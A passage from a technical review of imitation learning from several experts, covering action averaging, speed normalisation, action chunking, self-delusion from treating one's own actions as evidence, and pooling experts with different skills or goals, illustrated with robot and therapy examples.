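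Pan and colleagues propose a different cause. A robot makes small errors and drifts into situations that no demonstration covers. When the researchers simulated this drift, the flow and two-step policies chose actions closer to combinations of what the expert had done in similar situations. The researchers do not know why the extra step has this effect.

### The same path at different speeds

Experts can also differ in how fast they move. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate variation in path, such as going left or right around the Push-T block, from variation in speed along the same path. They regard different paths as useful strategies and different speeds as mostly noise.

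Differences in speed matter because many robot policies predict a fixed number of future actions at once, as an "action chunk". Suppose two operators making a sandwich move the robot's hand along the same line, but one covers only a third of it in the time the other takes to reach the end. The policy then has to learn two different chunks for the same starting camera image.

A robot should slow down to align a plug and pause while it pours, so setting every demonstration to one constant speed would be a poor solution. Shi and colleagues instead trained a small network, the action rate model, to predict from the camera images how far the robot will move in the next chunk. The network minimises squared error, so it learns the operators' average speed in similar scenes. They froze its image encoder to stop it from memorising the speed of individual recordings.

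They then adjusted the training data to match. Say a chunk has 30 actions and the predicted movement for a scene is 12 centimetres. A slow operator may take 45 actions to move that far, so the method resamples those 45 to 30. A fast operator may need only 20, which the method stretches to 30. Each example now follows its operator's original path at a typical speed. To limit the damage from bad predictions, the method always uses between half and one and a half times the normal chunk length.

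Shi and colleagues tested this by pre-training GO-1, a robot model, on a tenth of AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations on one type of robot. They then fine-tuned it to wipe a table, fold shorts, pour water and make a sandwich, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1 for the steps completed. The average score was 0.46 with the original data, 0.49 with adjusted pre-training data, and 0.53 with adjusted data in both stages. The paper's abstract reports the rise from 0.46 to 0.53 as a 15% gain. Without the adjustment, the model needed 2.5 times as much pre-training data to reach the same score.

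Pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32, and wiping the table improved least, from 0.66 to 0.70. In another experiment, the researchers adjusted only the fine-tuning data of a model pre-trained on the full collection. On both tasks they tried, the resulting model, GO-1-Pro, did better with 60 demonstrations than GO-1 did with 120.

These results show that uneven speed harms performance, but they don't show how much of the unevenness comes from having many operators. Shi and colleagues never varied the number of operators, and one person's speed also varies from day to day. They also didn't remove variation in path to check whether it is worth keeping.

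The remedy is itself a kind of averaging, since it moves every demonstration towards a speed that perhaps no operator used. The robot still improves, because a speed between two workable speeds usually works too. The exceptions are tasks where timing decides the outcome, which is why Shi and colleagues exclude table tennis. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated junction that a vehicle can cross safely by slowing down or speeding up. A speed in the middle may bring the vehicle to the crossing at the same time as the traffic it should avoid.

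### Little disagreement, or harmless disagreement?

Regression may score well because the benchmarks contain few real conflicts between experts, or because such conflicts do less harm than engineers feared. When Datres and colleagues ran their diagnostic on common benchmarks, they found barely more than one mode on average, which supports the first explanation.

Pan and colleagues argue that conflicts are rare because the data is sparse. Covering d measurements with even two values for each takes 2^d points, which is over a million when d is 20. Robomimic's datasets have a few hundred demonstrations, so a flexible network can follow one expert at one point and another expert nearby without having to average them.

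In a kitchen benchmark, human demonstrators completed four of seven jobs, such as opening a cabinet or turning a knob, in any order they liked. Over 1,000 runs, regression varied the order about as much as flow did. Regression always gives the same action for the same observation, but small differences between scenes were enough to change the order. If sparse data protect regression from averaging conflicting actions, that protection may weaken as datasets grow and such conflicts become common in near-identical situations.

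Demonstrations may conflict in only a few places in a task. *PRISM* (2026) reports that in Push-T, most demonstrations push the same way when the robot starts near a corner of the T, and they split between left and right only near the centre.

Jia and colleagues designed their policy around such places. It starts from a blend of noise and the robot's recent movements, rather than from pure noise, and a small network sets the blend. During training, the method finds the 20 recorded moments with the most similar recent movements and measures how much the demonstrators' next actions differed. It penalises the policy for using too little noise to cover those differences. Elsewhere, training shifts the blend towards the recent movements, which make learning easier because they are usually close to the right next action.

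They compared this policy with an ordinary flow policy and with a deterministic one that starts only from recent movements. In a simulated navigation task with four open routes, the deterministic policy sometimes reached the goal by a single route but often got stuck near an obstacle. On other simulated tasks with two valid options, it occasionally learned fastest but often failed completely.

Jia and colleagues also ran four tasks on real robots, each with two options demonstrated equally often. In one, a mango lay between a carrot and a daikon, and either vegetable was a correct choice. A robot that averaged the two reaches would go for the mango. The new policy's average success rate was 16.67% higher than the ordinary flow policy's, and it chose an action in about 5 milliseconds instead of 28. Each policy had only 10 or 20 trials per task, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

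Allowing for disagreement between demonstrations in every situation can also hurt performance. On a simulated cube-stacking task with one sensible strategy, the new policy reached 98% success after 100 passes through the data, compared with 86% for the deterministic policy and 58% for ordinary flow. Jia and colleagues suggest that a little noise helps even on this task, because it lets the policy absorb small differences between demonstrations that a deterministic policy has to treat as errors.

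The experiments with planned forks show that averaging can ruin a task, but their designers chose tasks where it would, so the results don't measure how often operators create such forks by accident. Ordinary benchmarks suggest that operators rarely do, at least when a few people record a few hundred demonstrations of a simple physical task. Therapy may be a harder case, since therapists from the five schools each replied differently to the same remark about a sister.

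As with the surgical robot, a policy that merely neglects some of the experts' options can still succeed. Zhang and colleagues trained a robot to place a shoe in four ways, each shown in about a quarter of the demonstrations. The trained policies used one of the ways in 38% of runs on average and succeeded every time.

Losing variety can limit what developers can do with the policy afterwards. Chew Chia and colleagues note that some systems draw many candidate actions from a policy and carry out the best one, which is pointless if the candidates are all alike. Reinforcement learning after imitation also depends on variety, because it shifts a policy towards the better actions among those it already samples. A robot that always uses the same grasp may score as well as one that uses four until it meets a new object that needs a different grasp.

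## Does the learner stay with one expert through a whole case?

A policy can match the experts at every step and still follow no single expert through a whole task, which takes many actions, or through a course of therapy, which takes hundreds of replies. A robot that always passes the block on the left can score as well as one that uses both sides, as long as each finishes the way it started on each attempt.

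### Matching every reply and still switching

Suppose one therapist answers every remark with a question about the patient's thoughts, and another always reflects the patient's feelings. A developer trains a policy on equal numbers of their sessions but lets it see only the patient's latest remark. Whatever the patient says, half the recorded replies are questions and half are reflections. The policy with the lowest cross-entropy loss therefore gives each type of reply a probability of ½.

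If this policy gives six replies, the first matches one of the therapists, and each of the next five has an even chance of matching the same one. The probability that all six match the same therapist is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. On average, the policy switches between therapists 2.5 times. Testing replies one at a time would not reveal this switching, because the policy gives each reply exactly as often as the therapists do.

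A policy without memory can also fail to follow a single expert. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes people who steer a robot to open a drawer and stop for several steps when the gripper reaches the handle. The scene barely changes while they wait. Suppose they always wait five steps and then pull. The data for that scene contain five waits for every pull, so a memoryless policy pulls with probability 1/6 at each step. It pulls immediately in a sixth of its attempts and is still waiting after ten steps in about another sixth.

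A learner without memory can sometimes tell from the current scene which expert it has been following. Once a robot has started around the left of an obstacle, its camera shows that it is on the left. Switching between experts is a danger mainly where the scene looks the same whichever expert the learner has been following.

### What a record of the session adds

Suppose the policy sees the whole session so far, h. Write πₖ(a | h) for the probability that therapist k would take action a next, and wₖ(h) for the probability that the session so far came from therapist k. The best prediction of the next action is a weighted sum of the therapists' policies:

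P(a | h) = Σₖ wₖ(h) πₖ(a | h)

After each action, Bayes' rule updates the weights. It multiplies each therapist's weight by the probability that this therapist would have taken the action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

wₖ(h, a) = wₖ(h) πₖ(a | h) / Σⱼ wⱼ(h) πⱼ(a | h)

If the patient's replies depend only on what the therapist said, and not on who the therapist is, they don't change the weights. Cross-entropy training on whole transcripts pushes a model towards this weighting rule without anyone programming it, because the rule gives the true frequency of each next action after each history.

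Suppose therapists from school A explore the patient's feelings in 80% of their replies, therapists from school B do so in 20%, and the data contain equal numbers of sessions from each school.

| Explorations so far | Weight on school A | Probability of exploring next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.79 |

Each exploration multiplies the odds on school A by four, and each reply of another type divides them by four. After three explorations in a row, the policy behaves almost exactly like a therapist from school A.

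The policy blends the schools' probabilities at each step, but it produces each complete session with the same probability as if we had picked one therapist at the start and followed that therapist throughout. This is because, when we multiply the probabilities of all the actions in a session, the rescaling terms cancel and leave Σₖ wₖ Πₜ πₖ(aₜ | hₜ), where wₖ is now therapist k's share of the data and the chance of picking that therapist. With the two unvarying therapists, the policy chooses the first reply by a coin toss, and that reply determines all the later ones.

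This equivalence does not hold under low-temperature sampling. A policy that always takes the most likely action will keep exploring once it has started, although even school A explores only four times in five.

Robots rarely benefit from such a record. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies conditioned on history usually perform very poorly. They attribute this to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with length, so that a few demonstrations cover very few of them. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes another problem, the "latching effect", in which a self-driving car given its past actions as input just repeats the last one. Language models can make better use of the record, since they routinely take the whole conversation as input and learn from far more data.

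### Variety in single steps and in whole runs

*Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diversity in single steps from diversity in trajectories, which are complete runs. The memoryless therapist reproduces the variety of single replies perfectly, but only 1 in 32 of its six-reply sessions could have come from either human therapist.

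Their remedy is to give each recorded run its own "style", a vector of ten numbers, rather than rely on memory. They train the policy to predict the run's actions from the current situation and this vector. Training also adjusts the vector, so it comes to encode what sets that run apart without anyone having to label the styles. At the start of a new run, the policy draws one of the stored vectors at random and keeps it until the run ends.

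In one of their mazes, a learner could easily switch routes at door 4. Half of the 100 recorded routes go through doors 6, 4 and 1, in that order, and the other half go through doors 7, 4 and 2. A policy that has no record of how it reached door 4 may join the first half of one route to the second half of the other.

The researchers compared how often each route appeared in the demonstrations and in the policy's runs, and added up the differences. A score of 0 means a perfect match and 2 means no overlap. Plain behaviour cloning scored 1.4 and failed to reach the goal in 40% of runs. The style policy scored 0.04 and always reached the goal. Two diffusion policies scored 0.10 and 0.14, so a policy can stay on one route without style vectors. A third, which predicted several actions at once, scored 0.64. The score doesn't show why a policy's routes differ from the demonstrations, because a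 policy that always took the same route would score 1, and so would one that chose at random at door 4.

The style policy's lead was larger when there were more routes to reproduce. On a task where a robot arm has 24 ways through a set of obstacles, the style policy scored 0.27 and the best diffusion policy scored 0.53, although all of these policies succeeded in nearly every run.

Holding to a recorded style made the policy less reliable. When the robot had to push a box into position, the style policy succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 85% to 91% for the diffusion policies. In a maze with 12 routes, its success rate fell from 100% to 45% when the starting point varied slightly. Each vector belongs to one recording, so the network isn't trained to combine it with situations outside that recording.

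Petitbois and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the network, pairing each vector with situations and actions from other runs as well as its own, and giving less weight to runs that differ more from its own. Each vector is still learned only from its own run. Success rose to 81% with the box and 68% in the altered maze. But on the robot tasks, this version reproduced the demonstrators' mix of routes less faithfully.

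### Choosing several actions at once

Most robot engineers reduce switching by having the policy draw several actions at once, in a chunk, because actions drawn together can follow one plan. If the two-therapist policy chose its replies in chunks of three, six replies would need two draws, and the chance of staying with one therapist would rise from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2.

Longer chunks make the robot slower to react. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight actions before choosing again worked best on most of their tasks. At the ten commands per second they used on a real robot, eight actions take less than a second. A chunk can keep a single movement consistent, but a whole case lasts much longer.

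Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) analysed this trade-off in *Bidirectional Decoding*. A demonstrator's actions depend on things the data do not show, such as a subgoal or handedness, and these persist over many steps. Within a chunk, each action follows on from the ones before, which gives the policy some of the benefit of memory. But the policy ignores anything unexpected until the chunk ends.

They measured both effects on Push-T by disturbing the robot's movements. The table shows success rates.

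| How the policy acts | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out each chunk | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Draws a new chunk at every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Draws many chunks at every step and selects one | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Choosing afresh at every step performs 15 percentage points worse without noise, but much better with it. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which favours chunks close to the one it selected a step earlier. Among these, it favours those that resemble a well-trained policy's output and differ from a poorly trained one's. The robot can then react at every step with less risk of changing strategy.

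Ordinary chunking does not ensure that consecutive chunks follow the same strategy. *SEAM* (2026) explains that a flow policy starts each chunk from fresh random noise, so one chunk may begin a grasp from above and the next may continue it from the side. Averaging the overlapping parts of two chunks is a common way to smooth the transition, but Liu and colleagues warn that the average of two strategies may not work. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) instead trains a second network to pick one of the overlapping predictions at each step, because carrying an object and inserting a screw require different balances between consistency and quick reactions.

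Chunking clearly improves results, but preventing switches may not be the main reason. Lazzati and colleagues compared it with a "delayed" policy, which never commits to a sequence of actions. It chooses a new action at every step, based on what the robot saw several steps earlier. On 90 simulated household tasks, the delayed policy succeeded in 94% of attempts, compared with 89% for chunking and 69% for a policy that acted on the latest image.

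On Tool-Hang, the assembly task, the delayed policy succeeded 52% of the time and chunking 75%. When Lazzati and colleagues picked a new delay at random for every step, success rose to 72%, even though the policy still didn't commit to a sequence of actions. The random-delay policy also matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm. They conclude that chunking works largely because it uses older observations, which contain less accumulated error, and because it combines predictions made over several delays.

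These experiments ran at 15 to 20 commands per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, but they improved considerably when the researchers grouped the commands into blocks of five. Consistency therefore matters over very short intervals. The trained policies also showed little multimodality, so they had few strategies to switch between. The results explain why chunking helps on ordinary benchmarks, but they are weak evidence about experts who pursue different plans.

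### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A policy can still make errors when it has a complete record of the session. Bayes' rule treats past actions as evidence of what the expert had in mind, but once the policy is running, those actions are its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call the resulting errors self-delusions in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box and always finds a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

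The error comes from an extra term in the update. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the outcome. When an expert who knows θ acts, the correct update is:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the action carries no information about it, and the middle term has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, meaning that someone set the action a rather than observing it. The model can still learn from what happens after its action, but not from the fact that it chose that action.

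A gambling task shows how strong the unwanted term can be. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, so a model that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by six, and they double despite the loss. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each rule, in which the model settled on a wrong machine twice with the faulty update and found the best machine every time with the correct one.

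More demonstrations can't solve this. If the model takes a different action from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Their solution needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can say what the right action would have been at each point the model reaches.

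*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests retraining the model on its own attempts instead. The simulated padlock had 15 switches, ten with a fixed setting and five whose setting changed from game to game. The demonstrators always knew the full code. A model trained on their games predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, whether or not their settings were correct. Retraining cut the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18 on the paper's measure. Its success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no information about the five changing settings.

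### Choosing a style or assuming a fact about the patient

Whether this kind of inference does harm depends on what is hidden. Ortega and colleagues point out that if someone filled the boxes to match the choice after it was made, the model would be correct to predict a prize. A therapist's school works in much the same way when a model imitates a pool of therapists, because there is no particular therapist for the model to misidentify. If its first reply happens to be a question about the evidence for a thought, the weight on CBT rises, and its next replies are more likely to continue in the same way.

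This inference keeps the replies within one school for the whole session. If the model treated its own replies as interventions here too, the weights on the schools would not change, and the two-therapist policy would go back to choosing a school at random for every reply. A developer who wants a consistent method therefore can't simply stop a model from drawing any conclusions from its own actions.

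The harmful case is the one where the experts acted on knowledge of the patient that the learner lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a teacher who knows which of several doors hides the best reward and opens it immediately. A student without that knowledge learns only how often each door was the right one.

Suppose patients fill in a questionnaire before their first session, and one in ten reports thoughts of suicide. The therapist reads it, asks those patients about their safety straight away, and does not raise the subject with the rest. The transcripts leave out the questionnaire. A model trained on them will ask about safety in one session in ten, regardless of who the patient is, so it will fail to ask nine out of ten patients at risk. When it doesn't ask, it will also continue the session as a therapist would with a patient who had reported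 no such thoughts, because every training session without the question was with such a patient.

What the patient says can correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden facts. A patient who talks openly about wanting to die reveals a great deal, so the danger is greatest with patients who say little.

A single reply can also prompt inferences about both the therapist's school and the patient's state. A reflection of feeling may come from a person-centred therapist, or from a CBT therapist who has noticed that the patient is close to tears. After producing one by chance, a model shifts towards the person-centred school, which is harmless, but also towards replies that suit a tearful patient. The transcript could look perfectly coherent even if the patient was not close to tears.

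Even an inference about style can lead to errors if the developer asks the model to imitate only successful cases. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which each player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners opened with a heart, because few who opened with a diamond went on to pick two more. A model that imitates the winners therefore usually opens with a heart, although it would have won if it had opened with a diamond. A model that imitates successful therapy sessions might likewise avoid starting an empty-chair exercise if many therapists in the data started one without finishing it. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful attempts removes this error in the limit.

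Chatbots differ from the models in these arguments because developers train them further after they have learned to predict text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that this extra training leaves a model able to tell its own writing from other text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models, and it predicted each next word with markedly more confidence when the answers were its own. The version without the extra training showed no such difference. In a separate test using open requests such as "Think of a food", the chat model usually settled on a topic before writing its first word, while the version without the extra training spread its answers over many topics.

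Settling on a topic early should help a model keep to one plan, at least within a single reply. The study does not show that models avoid self-delusion, because a model could recognise a sentence as its own and still treat it as evidence. G. and Lindsey did not test cases with hidden facts, and a model that gave too much weight to its own earlier guesses would also become more certain as it went on.

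## Can a blend of good methods be worse than each of them?

Blending experts' methods does no harm if every expert already does as well as anyone could, they all pursue the same goal, and the learner sees everything about the situation that matters. The learner can then switch between experts from step to step, mix them in any proportions, or follow the majority, and still match them all. Averaging their actions doesn't carry this guarantee, because the average can be an action that no expert took.

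### Why mixing the best actions is safe

The proof needs two quantities. V\*(s) is the highest total reward that anyone can expect from situation s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the total they can expect if they take action a now and act as well as possible afterwards. If r is the immediate reward and s′ the next situation, then:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + V\*(s′)]

An expert who achieves V\* takes only actions for which Q\*(s, a) = V\*(s), because any other action gives up reward that nobody can win back later. A mixture of such experts takes only these actions too, so at every step t:

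V\*(sₜ) = E[rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁)]

Summing these equations over a case of T steps cancels every V\* between the first and the last, because each appears on both sides. The last V\* is zero because no reward remains when the case ends. The expected total reward of the mixture is therefore V\*(s₀), the best possible. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, prove a more general version, the performance difference lemma, which implies that a policy falls short of the best by the expected sum of V\* − Q\* over the steps it takes.

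The proof requires the case to end, or later rewards to count for less (discounting), so that the last term vanishes. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives an example where neither condition holds. An agent can collect a reward of 1 by moving on, or it can stay put without penalty. Staying always counts as a best action because the agent can still collect the reward later, so an agent that stays forever takes only best actions and earns nothing.

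A blend of experts can fail in the same way. Suppose two connected rooms each have an exit. Expert A always leaves through the exit in room 2, and expert B through the exit in room 1. A learner that copies A in room 1 and B in room 2 walks back and forth forever. If there were a deadline or a penalty for delay, walking to the other room would no longer be a best action.

The proof also assumes that the learner has matched the experts. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many correct answers, any of which is acceptable. It proves that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, as behaviour cloning does, can fail to learn from limited data even if every demonstration is correct. Likelihood training fits how the demonstrators choose among correct answers, and that choice may follow no simple pattern. The paper's own method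 assumes only that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a limited set of candidates. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules and doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has.

### A weaker expert in the pool

Suppose expert A opens an ambitious plan and completes it successfully 90% of the time. Expert B would complete the same plan only 20% of the time, so B takes a safe route that works 80% of the time. A learner copies each of them half the time at every step. It succeeds with probability:

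½ × (½ × 90% + ½ × 20%) + ½ × 80% = 27.5% + 40% = 67.5%

The blend does worse than either expert. B's choice of the safe route is sensible given B's skill, but it isn't a best action in the proof's sense, because someone more skilled could get 90% from the same starting point.

The calculation assumes that the recordings show A and B continuing the half-finished plan equally often. B never starts the plan, so B's recordings of this second step must come from cases that A began, such as when a patient changes therapists. Without such cases, the learner can copy only A at the second step and succeeds 85% of the time. If B supplies a share q of the recordings at that step, the success rate is 85% − 35% × q, which falls below B's 80% once q exceeds one-seventh.

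Adding more data from A, the better expert, helps only slowly. If A supplies the same share of the recordings at both steps, the blend does worse than B alone until that share exceeds six-sevenths.

The loss arises because A and B differ at two connected points. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) proves a "line theorem" for discounted rewards: if two policies differ in only one situation, the value of any mixture lies between theirs. If they differ in more situations, the value can fall and then rise as the mixture shifts from one policy to the other.

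Cheng and colleagues warn that a fixed mixture of oracles, the experts a learner can consult, "can be quite bad even if only one oracle is bad". Their remedy starts from the rule of following, in each situation, the expert who would get the best result from there. They prove that this rule does at least as well as every expert. In the example it means following A throughout, which succeeds 90% of the time. The learner has to know how well each expert would do from each point, which ordinary demonstrations don't show. To find out, Cheng and colleagues let the learner begin a case, hand it over to an expert partway through and record the reward.

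Another approach is to estimate skill from the demonstrations. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture of actions from one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, in unknown proportions. They train a network to guess who produced each action. Because the demonstrators differ only in these proportions, the guesses can be used to group the actions, and the method alternates between scoring actions and re-estimating each demonstrator's skill. The researchers then ask an expert a few questions to identify which group is optimal. In simulated control tasks, the resulting policy performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal data, even when just 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal. But the model allows for only one good method, so it could easily classify a difference between two good methods as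 a difference in skill.

### When the learner can't see the plan

Even perfect experts can produce a bad blend if the learner doesn't see what they see. Suppose two plans each succeed 90% of the time, but switching between them partway leads to failure. If the situation at the halfway point looks the same under both plans, a learner without memory picks the wrong continuation half the time and succeeds in only 45% of cases. A record of the earlier steps would solve this problem, but it can't reveal facts that only the experts knew.

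*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proves that the best imitator averages the expert's action probabilities over everything the imitator can't see. The paper's example with four doors shows how badly this can turn out. One door is safe and gives 1 point, but opening it requires a code that the learner would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and only the expert knows which is which. The imitator picks among those three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. The safe door would be the best choice for anyone without the expert's knowledge, but the expert never needs it, so it never appears in the demonstrations.

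In another example from the same paper, an agent starts in the middle of a row of cells, with a goal at one end. Suppose each end is ten cells away and the learner sees only one cell ahead. An expert who knows where the goal is needs 10 steps. A learner that walks to one end and turns back if necessary takes 19 steps on average. A learner that imitates the experts has seen them go left and right equally often, so it moves at random until it sees an end, and needs about 91 steps.

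What the expert knows can also change during a case, as a patient's mood does. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows for this and treats fixed facts as a special case. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* proves that if the hidden fact becomes clear as the case goes on, learners trained on their own attempts learn to recover from their early mistakes and so do better than learners trained only on recordings.

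### Experts who want different things

Experts can also disagree about what matters, as when one driver cares mostly about speed and another about safety. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. Both drivers can be on this front, since neither could improve on their favoured aim without giving up some of the other.

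Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, prove that behaviour cloning on such experts' pooled data can produce a dominated policy, even with unlimited data. Their counterexample has a single situation and three actions:

| Action | Reward on aim 1 | Reward on aim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's choice | 1 | 0 |
| Expert 2's choice | 0 | 1 |
| An action neither expert takes | 5/6 | 5/6 |

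A policy trained on equal amounts of data from both experts takes each one's action half the time and averages ½ on both aims. The third action gives 5/6 on both, so it dominates the blend. It doesn't dominate either expert, because each gets 1 on their own aim.

No imitator could have learned the third action, since nobody demonstrated it. A learner that followed one expert throughout each case, without switching, would also average ½ on both aims, although each case would fully serve one aim. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the developer judges individual cases or the average over all of them. In tasks with several steps, switching can make the blend score below the average of the two experts on both aims.

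The obvious alternative is to train a separate policy for each expert. This keeps every policy near the front, but each expert must then supply enough data to cover every situation, even those where all the experts would do the same thing. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) aims to produce a range of policies for users with different priorities. It reports another difficulty, which is that simpler approaches often produce dominated policies when only two datasets are available.

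### Pooling only where the experts agree

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues look for a middle way, starting with neighbours on the Pareto front. Two policies are neighbours if, under some weighting of the aims, the best achievable results are exactly those on the line segment between theirs. The researchers prove that if two neighbours each take one fixed action per situation, we can turn one into the other by changing the action in each situation where they differ, one at a time, and every policy along the way is also on the front.

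The proof uses the same argument as the reassuring result. Both policies take only optimal actions under the shared weighting, so any combination of their actions is also optimal under it. Mixing experts with neighbouring priorities is therefore safe, and the danger comes from mixing experts whose priorities are further apart. The theorem also suggests that experts on the front will often agree, though it doesn't limit the number of situations in which two distant experts disagree.

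Their algorithm, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), produces one policy per expert:

1. Find every situation in which two experts took different actions.
2. Remove those situations from the pooled data.
3. Train each expert's policy on that expert's own data plus what remains of the pool.

The paper bounds the error ε of each policy, meaning that no other policy can beat it by more than ε on every aim. Let S be the number of situations where all the experts agree and D the number where they don't. Let N be the number of recorded actions from all experts and n the number from the expert in question. Then:

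ε = (C × S/N + D/n) / (e(1 − γ)²)

Here γ is the discount factor and e is about 2.718. C is how often this expert visits a shared situation relative to how often that situation occurs in the pool, taken at the worst-covered situation.

If ten experts supply equal amounts of data, visit the shared situations equally often, and disagree in 50 of 1,000 situations, then C is 1 and the bound is about a seventh of the bound for separate training. If only one expert ever visits a particular shared situation, C reaches its maximum for that expert and the guaranteed advantage disappears. The researchers also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method that learns one policy per expert from recordings alone can guarantee a better rate.

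An extension of the method handles recordings without the experts' names. It links two disputed actions if they occur in the same recording, and each connected group of actions then represents one expert. With 50 disputed situations, 1,000 independent samples and a 1% chance that a sample supplies any given link, the chance that any link is missing is at most about 0.2%. But the extension assumes that each expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that no two experts choose the same action in a disputed situation. Therapists would often break both assumptions. Without the second, sorting the actions by expert becomes a problem with no known efficient solution.

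### Treasure, mazes and a drone

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues ran experiments in three small simulated worlds, each with two experts at opposite extremes, and averaged the results over 100 trials. In all three, the policy trained on pooled data failed to reach the Pareto front, no matter how much data it had. Policies trained separately on each expert reached the front, and MA-BC reached it with less data. MA-BC's advantage grew when runs began from more varied positions, because the experts' paths then overlapped more.

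In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine chooses between small treasures nearby and larger ones further away. One expert saves time and the other seeks the most valuable treasure. The pooled policy acted at random wherever they disagreed. The nearest policy on the front also acted at random, but only in one cell, where it chose between two adjacent treasures.

With five recordings per expert, MA-BC made mistakes in four cells here, filling gaps in the time-saver's data with treasure-seeker moves that led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 recordings per expert, the time-saver's data contradicted the borrowed moves in three of those cells, and MA-BC stopped using them there. The method assumes that experts agree unless their data show otherwise, so it is least reliable when data are scarce.

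The maze has a corridor where each step carries a 10% risk of ending the run with nothing. The corridor ends at a fork, with gold down one branch and a gem down the other. Disagreement at the fork can't fully explain the pooled policy's failure, though the researchers blame it and describe it as the experts' only disagreement. If the experts differed only there, the agent would turn one way and carry on, and by the line theorem its results would lie between theirs. But runs can also begin inside a branch, and an expert who wants gold must then walk back out of the gem branch. The experts probably disagree along both branches, which would make the pooled agent wander back to the dangerous fork.

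The last test used a simulated drone with one fast expert and one that saves energy. A drone almost never returns to the same state, so the researchers pooled actions from nearby states if the actions were similar enough. A broad definition of "nearby" worked best with little data, and a stricter one worked best with more. This version has no guarantee, and the researchers set its similarity threshold using the experts' true control rules, which a developer would not normally have.

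How much such methods can help depends on how often experts conflict. *Open-MOPD* (2026) measured this for three language models that were teaching a smaller model and specialised in mathematics, code and following instructions. All three scored the same text, written by the smaller model. Their disagreement was typically well below the chosen threshold for conflict, at which one teacher gives a token about 2.7 times the probability that another does. Conflict between teachers was therefore unlikely to be the main reason the combined training worked poorly. But these teachers specialised in different subjects rather than using different methods for the same task. Small differences at each token can also add up to a different plan over a long text.

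### A checklist for a new field

Before pooling experts in a new field, a developer can ask:

- **Do the experts want the same things, in the same proportions?** If not, keep track of who did what, and pool only where they agree.
- **Do the recordings show what the experts knew and what they had already started?** The learner will average over anything missing.
- **How well does each expert handle a case that another expert began?** B's 80% success rate gave no hint of the 20% that ruined the blend.
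- **At how many points in a case do the experts differ?** If there is only one, a mixture's results will usually lie between theirs. If there are several, check whether later steps depend on earlier ones.
- **Does delay cost anything?** If not, a learner can keep putting off the step that matters.
- **Would an action halfway between two experts' actions work?** If not, choose a training method that doesn't average them.

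## Can a pooled model do better than the experts it copied?

A model that copies several experts can do better or worse than all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model "transcends" its experts if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. They argue that experts make different mistakes, so a model can avoid most of these by taking the most common action across the pool.

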